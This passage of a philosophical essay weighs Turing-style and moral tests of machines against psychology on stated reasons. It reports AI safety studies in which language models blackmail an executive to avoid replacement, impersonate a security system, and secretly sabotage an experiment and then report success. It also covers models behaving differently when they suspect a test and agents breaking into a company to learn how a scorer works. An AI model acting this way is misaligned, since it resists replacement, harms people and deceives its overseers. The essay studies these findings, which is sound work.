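The verdict about the nine friends is weaker support for T3. Taking away the rights of a friend who has a mind would be a terrible wrong, while leaving rights with a mindless robot might do rather little harm. A cautious person could therefore spare all nine and still doubt that some of them have minds. Harnad makes a similar point in a footnote about a lifelong pen-pal that turns out to be a computer. He accepts Searle's argument that running the program would not give it understanding, yet he expects that most of us would refuse to unplug it, partly because one possible mistake is so much worse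 than the other. Even if Searle confessed to having run the program by hand all those years, most of us would want to send one last letter to say goodbye. If we would also feel this reluctance at T2, it can't show that doubt should end at T3.

### Whether a pass is evidence

Harnad does not claim that the nine friends have minds, since even a T5 candidate might only behave as if it had one. Physicists also believe in things they can't observe, but their theories don't work without those things. Harnad argues that a theory of human behaviour would make the same predictions whether or not the person felt anything. The difference would matter only to the candidate, who would suffer if we guessed wrong. In an online discussion twenty years later, Harnad (2011) still denied that passing T3 by definition entails understanding.

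In 1991 Harnad went further and wrote that he had "no evidence" that anyone else had a mind. Hauser asks how the TTT can then be a better test than Turing's, since neither would provide any evidence of a mind. Harnad had even claimed that the TTT gave scientists the best chance of finding the physical conditions for having a mind.

Harnad replied that the TTT is a better test of whether engineers have reproduced human abilities, because a robot can fail to match humans in more ways than a pen-pal can. He added that failing the test could count as evidence that a robot has no mind, although we never have positive evidence of any mind but our own.

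That last combination is impossible on the usual account of evidence. Before the test, the probability that the candidate has a mind must be an average of two figures, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(mind) = P(mind | pass) × P(pass) + P(mind | fail) × P(fail)

If failing the test would lower the probability that a candidate has a mind, passing must raise it, because the probability before the test is the weighted average of the probabilities after each result. The rise may be small. Harnad can therefore keep his claim that no test proves a mind, but Hauser is right that a pass is some evidence of one.

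Hauser also objects that the TTT asks for much more than we ask of each other. Harnad had said that his test "just amounts to calling a spade a spade", and Hauser answers that it is more like calling a steam shovel a spade. We say that a dog wants to go out because it scratches at the door, without checking whether it can discuss the weather. Hauser traces the idea behind the TTT to Descartes, who proposed in 1637 that we could recognise machines by their failure to use words as we do or to act sensibly in all the situations of life. Descartes thought that animals failed both tests and had no minds.

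In *Propositionality*, a post on his blog, Harnad agrees that dogs think, want and know things, although they can't put any of it into statements. He suggests a separate scale for each species. He defends starting with people who have all their senses as a choice of method, since blind people obviously have minds too. These replies are sensible, but they imply that failing the test is poor evidence of lacking a mind. A dog fails the human test completely, and Harnad is still confident that it has a mind.

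### Whether Turing's screen was enough

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that even the written test (T2) is too hard. He imagines a committee of sports professors who certify people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. When critics suspect that someone might manage this by a trick, the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Nobody could lift the first rock, so the second adds nothing. French thinks moving from T2 to the Total Turing Test (T3) is the same mistake.

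French's interrogator asks which smells nicer, fresh bread or a newly mown lawn, and whether Flugly would be a good name for a film star or a teddy bear. She has already put a long list of such questions to a random sample of people. In the test, she judges the human to be the player whose answers are statistically closer to theirs. He calls the questions subcognitive because the answers depend on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing.

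The interrogator can examine the players' bodies by text. She tells them to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not part. A machine without human hands would need a detailed theory of the hand's muscles to predict this, and engineers would have no reason to build the same quirk into a robot.

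French and Harnad agree about more than this dispute suggests. Harnad cites French's earlier work to support his view that written conversation draws on bodily experience. French also says that symbols alone are probably not enough to build an intelligent machine, although they are more than enough to test one. However, French is mistaken when he says that a machine that did not look human would fail T3 at once, because Harnad excludes appearance from the test.

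French's confidence that no machine could pass without having lived a human life now looks less justified. GPT-4.5 has no body and had no childhood, yet judges took it for the human in most of its games. Those games were five minutes of small talk, which is not the test French had in mind, but he also assumed that programmers would have to supply the answers to his questions one by one. A language model can learn from what people have written about smelling bread, and French's own paper gives the answer to his question about ring fingers. A long list of newly invented questions might still expose a model, but this needs to be tested, because French's argument does not settle it.

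### Conversation without a body

The same models cast doubt on Harnad's prediction that written fluency would require robotic abilities. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) presents a long dialogue with GPT-4 and admits that he was surprised by what it could do. He maintains that it does not understand, but says that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. Searle's argument still applies in principle, because a person could carry out the model's computations by hand.

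His explanation is that the model relies on other people's grounding. It learns from text by writers whose words were connected to things, and at a large enough scale the patterns in their statements may partly resemble the patterns in the world. He offers this as a hunch, along with several others about the structure of language.

Harnad's prediction stands as long as language models fall short of a lifelong T2, but it is false if one eventually passes without ever having had a body. Harnad addressed that case in 2001, when he said that a pure program which passed T2 would lack a mind, as Searle had shown. He would therefore say that the model lacks a mind in either case, but in the second his conclusion would rest on the Chinese Room alone, as Hauser complained in 1993.

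Adding a camera and arms to a language model does not satisfy him either. On the blog that carries *Propositionality*, he comments on a promotional video of a robot that handles objects and talks about them using OpenAI's software. He calls it a toy, because it can act on only a few of the things it can discuss. He also thinks its makers built it in the wrong order. A two-year-old first learns to recognise and handle things, then attaches names to them, and only then learns from what adults say. A robot that had begun this way could use ChatGPT as a tutor. A chatbot with added sensors has learnt the words first, and he thinks it can't get from them to the things they name.

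Harnad does not really demonstrate this last claim. Human infants show that the route from things to words works, but not that it is the only one. A machine that started with words and ended up doing everything people do would still pass T3, and by Harnad's own criterion we would then have no reason to treat it differently from the friends in his thought experiment.

Other writers dispute his starting point. *Understanding AI* (2024) also appeals to how large bodies of text mirror the world, but concludes that language models already understand what they write in an elementary sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that their understanding is genuine, not simulated. By contrast, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate one of two people by eavesdropping on their messages. They say it will never grasp what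 the messages mean, however good its predictions are.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets the word "understanding" aside because critics use it for several different complaints. One is that a model's words have no connection to things, and another is that the model doesn't intend to communicate anything. A robot body might answer the first complaint without answering the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided".

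### A test for a community

The philosopher Paul Schweizer thought that even the TTT was too limited, because it tests one robot among people who already have a language and a culture. The robot might fit in by borrowing what those people had created. His "Truly Total" Turing Test is whether robots of that kind, living together over time, could produce a language and a society comparable to ours.

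The worry seems more pressing now that machines learn to talk from an enormous store of human writing. But children also learn language from others, and nobody doubts that they have minds on that account. Schweizer's test would tell us whether a type of machine could have originated abilities like ours, which is worth knowing, but it would be a strange condition to impose on one of the nine friends. French rejects Schweizer's test, as he rejects the TTT, because he thinks the written test already excludes every machine.

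### The patient or the machine

Harnad's friends might lose their rights if we decided that they had no minds. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), the philosopher Robert Sparrow proposed a test of moral standing that presents the choice more directly. A fire cuts the power to a hospital, and the senior doctor can keep only one of two patients on life support. She chooses one, and the other dies. Later the hospital's diagnostic computer, which can pass the Turing test, begins to draw on the remaining power as its own battery fails. The computer begs her to spare it, but she must either switch it off, destroying it for good, or let the surviving patient die. No other lives depend on her decision.

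A machine passes Sparrow's test if the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first, so that saving the machine might sometimes be reasonable. The doctor knows which candidate is the machine, and passing does not depend on how well the computer pleads.

Many philosophers hold that a person is anything with enough self-awareness, reason and capacity for pleasure and pain. Sparrow points out that engineers could presumably go on improving a machine in all these respects until, by this definition, the doctor would always have to let the patient die. He concludes that the definition is flawed. Drawing on Wittgenstein and the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that our idea of a person depends on responses such as grief, sympathy and remorse. The doctor might see the dead patient's face in her dreams for years. Sparrow thinks we could not take her seriously if she said the same about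 the computer.

Sparrow imagines a machine like a filing cabinet covered in lights. An engineer tells us which patterns mean that it is in pain, and we try to be kind to it. Then she comes back and says she was reading from the wrong manual. Sparrow argues that we then can't be sure the new manual is right, or that the cabinet feels anything at all. With people, we don't start from a manual. We see that a man who has burnt his hand is in pain, and we feel concern for him without first inferring anything about his mind.

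Sparrow extends this doubt to androids that look and behave exactly like people. He says we might respond to them as persons for a while, but would have to withdraw that response when we learnt that they were manufactured. Harnad holds that learning this gives us no evidence about whether they have minds. The filing cabinet example does not settle the disagreement, because the doubt there arose from our inability to read the lights, whereas we could see without a manual that one of the nine friends was upset.

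In a footnote, Sparrow leaves room for artificial beings with organic bodies. Whether they could pass might depend on whether we saw them as individuals with their own histories or as units a factory could replace. The three T5 friends have flesh, blood and forty years of history, so they might keep their standing on his view. The T3 and T4 friends have the same history but would lose their standing because of what they are made of. Sparrow would need to explain why material should outweigh history, and his argument about the manual does not explain this.

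## Whether seeing the body and the deed removes the veil

Harnad's robot needs a body because people can do things that words alone can't show. A judge of moral competence has a simpler reason to want the robot to have one. Any robot can say that it would look after a patient, but if it has arms, anyone in the room can see whether it opens the drugs cupboard. In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz considered whether bodies and real deeds could rescue the moral Turing test, and concluded that these could not.

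### The case against the test

Their argument against the MTT runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine passes an imitation game by persuading a judge, so the game rewards persuasion, including deception.
2. The judge has no access to the reasoning behind the machine's answers.
3. Giving a good reason for an act is not the same as acting on that reason.
4. People may reasonably demand more of a machine than that it match a human being, especially if it is capable of more.
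5. A pass is therefore not enough to justify trusting a machine with moral decisions.

They propose replacing the test with verification, in which engineers design a machine so that people can check how it will decide before it acts.

The conclusion is about trust, and a machine that passes might still be good. But the conclusion conflicts with Bohn's view that passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally. Someone who holds that view has to explain how questioning alone could show that a machine acts on the reasons it gives, or else let the judge see some of its acts.

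### A total moral test

Suppose a hospital takes the second course and combines the moral test with Harnad's. The robot works on a ward for months, handing out medicine, calling doctors and sitting with frightened patients. Arnold and Scheutz accept that embodiment would bring real action into the test, but argue that the more real the action is, the less it is a test or an imitation.

A hospital that tests the robot by letting it give morphine to an actual patient is already relying on the judgement it wanted to assess. It could have the robot give salt water to an actor instead, but then nobody's life would depend on the decision. A player at a keyboard can imitate a nurse without nursing anyone, but a robot that gives the right dose has relieved a patient's pain, and the patient has no reason to care whether it moved like a nurse.

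Tests can have real stakes, so the earlier point about them is too strong. Learner drivers take their test on public roads, and student nurses give real drugs with a qualified nurse beside them. These arrangements are acceptable because the supervisor can step in. But an examiner who grabs the wheel never finds out what the learner would have done next, and the learner knows throughout that the examiner is there. Testing with real stakes therefore makes it hard to observe the failures that matter most.

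The point about imitation is right but less serious, because a hospital doesn't need its robot to pass for human, and the comparative test already no longer included that requirement.

Arnold and Scheutz's last and most serious objection is that even a total moral test leaves a veil between the machine's processing and its action. On a night when another dose would be dangerous, Robot A and Robot B both leave the cupboard shut. The judge sees this happen, but knows no more about why either robot refused than an interrogator who had read two identical refusals.

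Watching a robot's body and actions may tell people little about what controls it. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* reports an experiment in which participants had to work out whether a person or a piece of software was controlling a Sony AIBO robot dog. Participants could see everything the dog did, but the results from three versions of the test suggested that they were guessing. The researchers attributed this to people's lack of experience with robots, so practice might help. They were studying whether people would treat a robot as having moral value, but someone judging its competence faces the same difficulty.

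Arnold and Scheutz also discuss a version in virtual reality. A simulated patient can die without anyone being hurt, so the experimenters can let a bad decision run its course. This answers much of the worry about stakes. They could also give the human player and the machine identical simulated bodies, so that the judge would see what each did without knowing which was which. Arnold and Scheutz nevertheless think such a test can't stand alone, because the judge would still see only the performance, not the process behind it. A simulation is also limited to the scenes somebody thought to build, and a machine that can tell the simulation from a real ward may behave differently in each.

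### How well the premises hold

Plenty of evidence supports the premise about persuasion. GPT-4.5 did far better in Jones and Bergen's games when it was given a persona, and the people whom Aharoni and colleagues surveyed preferred a chatbot's moral explanations to a student's before they knew the source of either. But the problem comes from the rules of the game, which experimenters can change. The philosopher Markus Pantsar asks why anyone should connect intelligence with the ability to deceive. In his alternative test, an AI joins a community of people and passes if they have not identified it as a computer after enough dealings with it. Longer acquaintance makes bluffing harder, but the AI still has to hide that it is a machine. A moral test could instead tell the judges which agent is the machine. Its skill at persuasion would then matter only where the judges relied on its own account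 of what it had done.

The premise about inaccessible reasoning covers both the veil and opacity. An organiser could lift the veil by handing over the program, but if the machine is opaque, there may be nothing readable to hand over. Since 2016, developers have built language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge can read this reasoning, and it would largely answer Arnold and Scheutz if it were a reliable record of the process that produced the answer. It is not always reliable, so the premise still holds in a weaker form.

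A machine can give a reason without acting on it by stating a principle and then breaking it, or by acting acceptably and misreporting why. Watching what the machine does exposes the first kind, hypocrisy, but not the second, as with Robot B, whose stated reason fits what it did.

The experiments in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, produced clear cases of hypocrisy. The researchers gave 16 language models the role of Alex, an agent with control of a fictional company's email. Alex learnt from the messages that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was going to replace Alex with another system that day. In the main version, the researchers had also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. They designed the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way to prevent the replacement. Over 100 runs per model,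 Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

The models could often state the principle they were about to break. In its written reasoning, Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical", but used it anyway. When the researchers instructed the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37 per cent of runs. In a conversational MTT, any of these models could have explained what is wrong with blackmail.

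One run is closer to Robot B. Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair instead of blackmailing him, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required the notification. Its written reasoning gave a different purpose, which was to distract Kyle from the shutdown by causing a crisis. Someone who saw only the email would have known what the model did and how it justified it, but would have been wrong about the reason.

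These models are now old, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. But the premise requires only that a machine can recite a principle without following it, however rarely, and these runs leave little doubt that this is possible.

The last premise, that people may demand more of machines, is plausible. A tired nurse may forget to check whether two drugs interact, and most people would forgive her. A robot that could check in a second but skipped it because nurses often do would not deserve the same forgiveness. One design may also work on a thousand wards at once, so a hidden fault can harm far more patients than one bad nurse. But this premise supports a higher standard of behaviour as readily as it supports examining how the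 robot works. A hospital could demand that its robot never miss an interaction and check this without knowing anything about its workings. The premise gives the hospital grounds to ask for more than good results only when it is combined with the premise about acting on reasons.

### One bad night and a long record

Evidence that someone can think seems to accumulate despite mistakes, but a single act can outweigh all the earlier evidence that someone is moral. A nurse who poisons one patient loses her good name, however well she treated the others, whereas a mathematician who gets one proof wrong is still a mathematician.

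The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Evidence of thinking can also be overturned, for example if we discover that a brilliant pen-pal copied every letter out of a book. And a nurse who gives a fatal dose does not always lose her reputation for kindness. Her colleagues may still think of her as kind if she misread a label at the end of a double shift, but they will start to question her earlier kindness if she meant to kill the patient. In each case, people doubt the earlier evidence because they learn how the letters or the death came about, which they could not have learned from the deed alone.

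Still, people trust one another based on long records, and they are mostly right to. A defender of behavioural tests can reasonably ask why a machine should not earn trust in the same way. Part of the answer is that a record helps only if it includes nights on which Robot A and Robot B would act differently, and such nights may be rare in ordinary work.

We know roughly what tempts our colleagues, because they share our needs and weaknesses and we see them tempted over the years. We have no such familiarity with a new kind of machine. Anthropic's researchers also ran control versions of their scenarios in which nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals did not conflict with the company's. No model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential documents, in one of 100 runs. A company that had employed Alex for years in those conditions would have seen almost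 no misconduct, and would have had no warning of what the same model might do when it was about to be replaced.

A machine's track record also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time researchers repeated Jones and Bergen's games with longer conversations. A nurse with twenty years of service is still the same person, so her record still applies, but people may have to build trust in a new version of a model from the beginning.

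However, an experimenter can put a model in the same situation a hundred times and change a single detail, which nobody can do with a colleague. Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals and showed, without examining anything inside the models, that the blackmail depended on at least one of them. A hospital could test its robots the same way. It would keep the danger of the dose constant and vary the price, and if the refusals changed with the price, it would know that it had Robot B. Arnold and Scheutz's second premise needs qualifying, because well-designed behavioural tests can reveal something about why a machine acts as it does.

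The method relies on the robot treating the arranged nights as it would treat any others.

### When a moral test begins

Arnold and Scheutz ask when a moral test begins. Turing's game begins when the interrogator sits down at the teleprinter. But if a man applying for a job in a care home steals an umbrella from the waiting room, an interviewer who ignores the theft because the interview hasn't started has misunderstood what the interview is for.

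Moral tests are unusual in that a candidate who spots one can often get full marks simply by deciding to. Almost anyone can be honest for a few hours, for example. The best moral tests would therefore take the candidate by surprise or continue indefinitely. In a test of ability, knowing that the exam has started does not help a student who can't do the sums. A candidate can hide an ability, as Turing's machine did when it made mistakes in arithmetic, but pretending to have one is harder.

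Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, includes the standard of "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". This is a sensible standard for a machine or a care worker. To check whether a machine meets it, researchers need to compare what the machine does when it recognises a test with what it does when it doesn't, and they have begun to do this with language models.

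Researchers call a system's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 research showing that leading models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. This does not establish that they consider the question unprompted while working. Anthropic's blackmail study therefore included a version in which the researchers added a notice to Claude Opus 4's instructions, saying that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first deliberate over which.

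In 500 runs, the model said it was in an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and in a real deployment 21.4 per cent of the time. It gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it had said the situation was real (about 59 of 107) and in 6.5 per cent of those where it had said it was an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

Blackmail was not more common when the model called the situation a test. This counts against the idea, which some people had suspected, that models blackmail in such scenarios only because they recognise a far-fetched story and play along with it. The scenario was far-fetched, and the researchers had revised it repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour from two Claude models, but they suggest that their measurements may underestimate how badly the models would behave in more realistic surroundings.

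They caution that what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour, so the figures group runs by the model's statements rather than its beliefs. The comparison also doesn't establish whether calling the scene real influenced the model's choice of blackmail, since something else in the run might have led it to do both.

Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs when its goals conflicted with the company's, and in 86 per cent when it faced replacement without such a conflict. With the notice, it blackmailed him less often, even in the runs it called real. Anthropic thinks models may normally assume a situation is real unless someone raises the question. If so, raising it changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe.

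### Changing what the model thinks of the test

A stronger experiment would change whether the model recognises a test and keep everything else the same. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published a study that came close to this. They looked for covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings.

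The models often remarked in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, which weakens an otherwise excellent result. The researchers therefore edited the reasoning, adding or removing such remarks, and let the models continue. Covert actions became rarer when the remarks were added and more common when they were removed. Some of the improvement from 13 to 0.4 per cent may therefore come from the model becoming better at noticing tests, though the study does not show that all of it does.

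Later results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a finding by Aranguri and Bloom (2026) that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. Mentioning a test and behaving well may go together in many models, but the mention itself probably affects behaviour in only some of them.

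Lynch and colleagues found a case that does not fit the usual pattern. They gave models the role of a research agent at an AI company, where the team was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so the job finished normally but changed nothing. The model then reported success, and admitted the replacement only when a simulated colleague asked whether the summary had left out any changes.

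Gemini secretly interfered in this way in 11 of its 20 runs. In 12 runs it remarked that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. If recognising a test reliably improved behaviour, sabotage should have been less common in the runs where Gemini made that remark. With so few runs, the figures are compatible with an effect in either direction, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, it would be rash to correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

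Researchers also can't assume that a model has failed to detect a test because it doesn't mention one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model deliberately trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Researchers look for runs in which the model writes the hints without mentioning a test, because the hints show that it has detected one. This works because researchers trained the habit in advance. A judge on a ward has no comparable sign to look for, since an honest robot and one that has recognised the examiner would both behave well.

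Ordinary models show a similar separation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' internal signs of test recognition with what they wrote, and found that the two can differ. They also found signs of test recognition in models that had only learnt to predict text, before any training as assistants. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may behave more safely in tests because they learnt about evaluations in training, without ever mentioning evaluations. If that is right, each well-known moral test becomes less informative as people write about it.

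These findings support Arnold and Scheutz on virtual reality. A simulated ward lets experimenters safely watch a robot make a fatal decision, but the robot's good conduct there is weak evidence if it can recognise a simulation. Making the ward more realistic would help, but at the limit the robot would be treating real patients and the test would no longer be safe.

### Saying what the machine did

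Even with a complete record of how a machine behaved when it did not suspect it was being tested, a judge may not know what to call a particular act.

In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing down his company. One file listed a $35,000 payment to Marcus. He told the model that the entry was outdated and confusing, and asked it to clean up the file. The model replaced the entry with a general line for reserves. The edit is fully recorded, but it could have been either part of a cover-up or careless clerical work. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The model was evidently able to recognise the problem, but it may not have done so when it changed the file.

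Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and carries on. To decide between these explanations, they look at the alternatives the model had, what it did in similar runs, and its written reasoning, which they treat with caution. A judge who saw only the two versions of the file would have no basis for choosing between the explanations.

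Investigators met the same difficulty outside a simulation in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to read the agents' messages and written reasoning before they could say that the main aim seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

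## Stated reasons and actual causes in people

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' messages to one another. When a person does something puzzling, we usually ask her why. Her answer can be wrong in several ways, only some of which involve dishonesty.

### How reasons and causes come apart

Suppose a nurse refuses a patient another painkiller and says the dose would be unsafe. If she knows she refused because he had been rude to her, she is lying. Hypocrisy concerns a person's principles more than any single statement. A nurse who teaches students to treat rude patients fairly, and then makes this patient wait, is a hypocrite even if she never lies about it.

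Weakness of will can look like hypocrisy from outside. This nurse sincerely believes that rude patients deserve equal treatment, and she knows at that moment that she ought to fetch the tablets. But she is tired and angry, and her principle doesn't control what she does, so she doesn't fetch them. An observer might tell her from the hypocrite only later, by whether she regrets it.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalisation as performing an action and then concocting the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. He says people often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. The nurse might snap at the patient, look at his chart afterwards, notice an earlier dose and come to believe that it had worried her all along. A critical commentary, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), denies that this is the typical form. People also rationalise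 in advance, as when a dieter outside a cake shop decides that he has walked far enough today to justify a cake.

Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason that played no part in producing the act. It overlaps with rationalisation, but a person can confabulate without wanting to look good, even about something as trivial as a choice of socks.

A liar knows the real reason and may reveal it under sharp questioning or out of guilt, but someone who confabulates doesn't know it, so further questions only give her a chance to improve her story.

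### The honest shopkeeper

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Kant points out that this honest treatment does not show that the shopkeeper acts from duty or a principle of honesty, because a reputation for fair prices is also good for business.

Philosophers distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason for charging a child the fair price is that it would be wrong to take advantage of the child's ignorance, and this justifies the price whether or not the shopkeeper ever thinks about it. His motivating reason is the reason he actually charges it, which in Kant's example may be profit. If a customer asks why he doesn't overcharge children, the question could mean either why the fair price is right or why he charges it. The answer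 "because it would be wrong" is true for the first question but may be false for the second.

Whether a shopkeeper charges the right price out of honesty or for profit affects how much credit he deserves and what we can expect him to do next. If he cares about profit, he may cheat a tourist who is leaving tomorrow and speaks to nobody in town, while a shopkeeper who cares about honesty will not. His motive matters much less when we judge whether the price is right, since anyone can compare it with what other people pay. Similarly, a doctor can check a nurse's claim that a dose is unsafe by reading the chart, without knowing why the nurse made it.

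Some causes of behaviour are not reasons of either kind. Hunger may make people act more harshly, for example, but it is not their reason for doing so. Psychologists have found many causes like this, and the people affected rarely mention them.

### Planting a cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic collection of findings that people's stated reasons can differ from the actual causes of their behaviour. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

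The researchers had not expected this result. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work. But because they had put four identical pairs on the table, they could rule out people's claims to have chosen a pair for its superior quality.

In another study, researchers planted a cause by having 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon". They later asked the students to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

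Some of these explanations may have been true. If 10 per cent of students would have given the expected answer without the word pairs, about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs would probably have done so anyway. Some of them may really have said "Tide" because of their mothers. The experiment shows that the word pairs influenced the group, but it can't identify which students they influenced. A judge therefore can't use a result like this alone to determine why one particular person acted.

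Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by consulting a theory of what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the process itself. The theory gives the right answer when the true cause is obvious, but otherwise people confidently give a wrong one. A study by the psychologist Norman Maier supports this. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to hang a weight on one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When pressed, fewer than a third credited his hint.

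Even the people who said the hint had helped them may have been guessing. Maier first gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and then gave them the useful one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on emergencies are a case closer to morality. People were less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses were present. The researchers asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants persistently denied that the others had affected them. People who had not taken part but were told about the experiments also predicted that the number of witnesses would make no difference. The participants' accounts of themselves were thus no better than a stranger's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts. The participants also had a motive to deny the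 influence, since few people want to say that they left someone to suffer because others were present.

These experiments do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at choosing them, because most of the influences they expected to have an effect had none, and several they had dismissed did. Their examples are also mostly quick, minor choices. Someone who has spent a month deciding whether to report a colleague has gone over her reasons many times before she acts, and doing so may well help cause her decision.

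### Taking the reasons away

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence uses a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that the usual objections would not apply. When people raised an objection, an interviewer answered it by pointing to the relevant detail.

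*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental paper from Lund University, reported the results of interviews with 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* lists the other cases the students were asked about, which included a story about cannibalism, an invitation to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach, and a request to sign away one's soul. At the start, 20 per cent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was all right. After the interviewer had answered their objections, only 32 per cent did. Many of the others said things like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

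The experiment removes a stated reason and checks whether the verdict changes. If someone cites the risk of a deformed baby as their reason for condemning Julie and Mark, and still condemns them after agreeing that there was no risk, then the risk seems not to have produced the verdict. But this follows only if the person really came to believe that there was no risk.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that people had believed the story's assurances. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable these were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret and 20 for the claim that sex would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

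They then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. None of the 21 changed their minds after hearing the counter-arguments, though most withdrew one or more of their reasons, and 15 at some point chose an option saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. All 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences, which counts against the usual reading that these students were dumbfounded. When the interviewers pointed out to 17 of them that these doubts contradicted their decision to drop their reasons, all 17 accepted that they should not have dropped them. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody came to harm.

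In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who believed the story's assurances and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen did, and four of these had condemned Julie and Mark. In interviews, one of the four dropped the verdict, another dropped the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle but could not reconcile them. The researchers therefore estimate the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. One in 14 would be a fairer figure, because the other 39 had beliefs that would have given them a reason to condemn the act, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded.

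The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that people had no reasons, but it does not show that those reasons produced their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues allow that some of the students may have felt that the pair had done wrong and inferred from this that they would suffer. In that case the verdict came before the belief in harm, much as Haidt supposed. Their third study can't settle the order, because participants gave their verdicts first and were asked about harm four weeks later.

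In the continuing dispute, *Just wrong?* (2023) reports evidence of dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and one drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and argues that an unspoken belief in harm does not adequately explain it. Even if dumbfounding is common, people who say "I can't explain it" are being unusually honest, since they have at least not invented an explanation. Students who do better in the interview, by finding an objection that the interviewer can't answer, may be no clearer about what caused their judgment.

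### Answers that changed on the page

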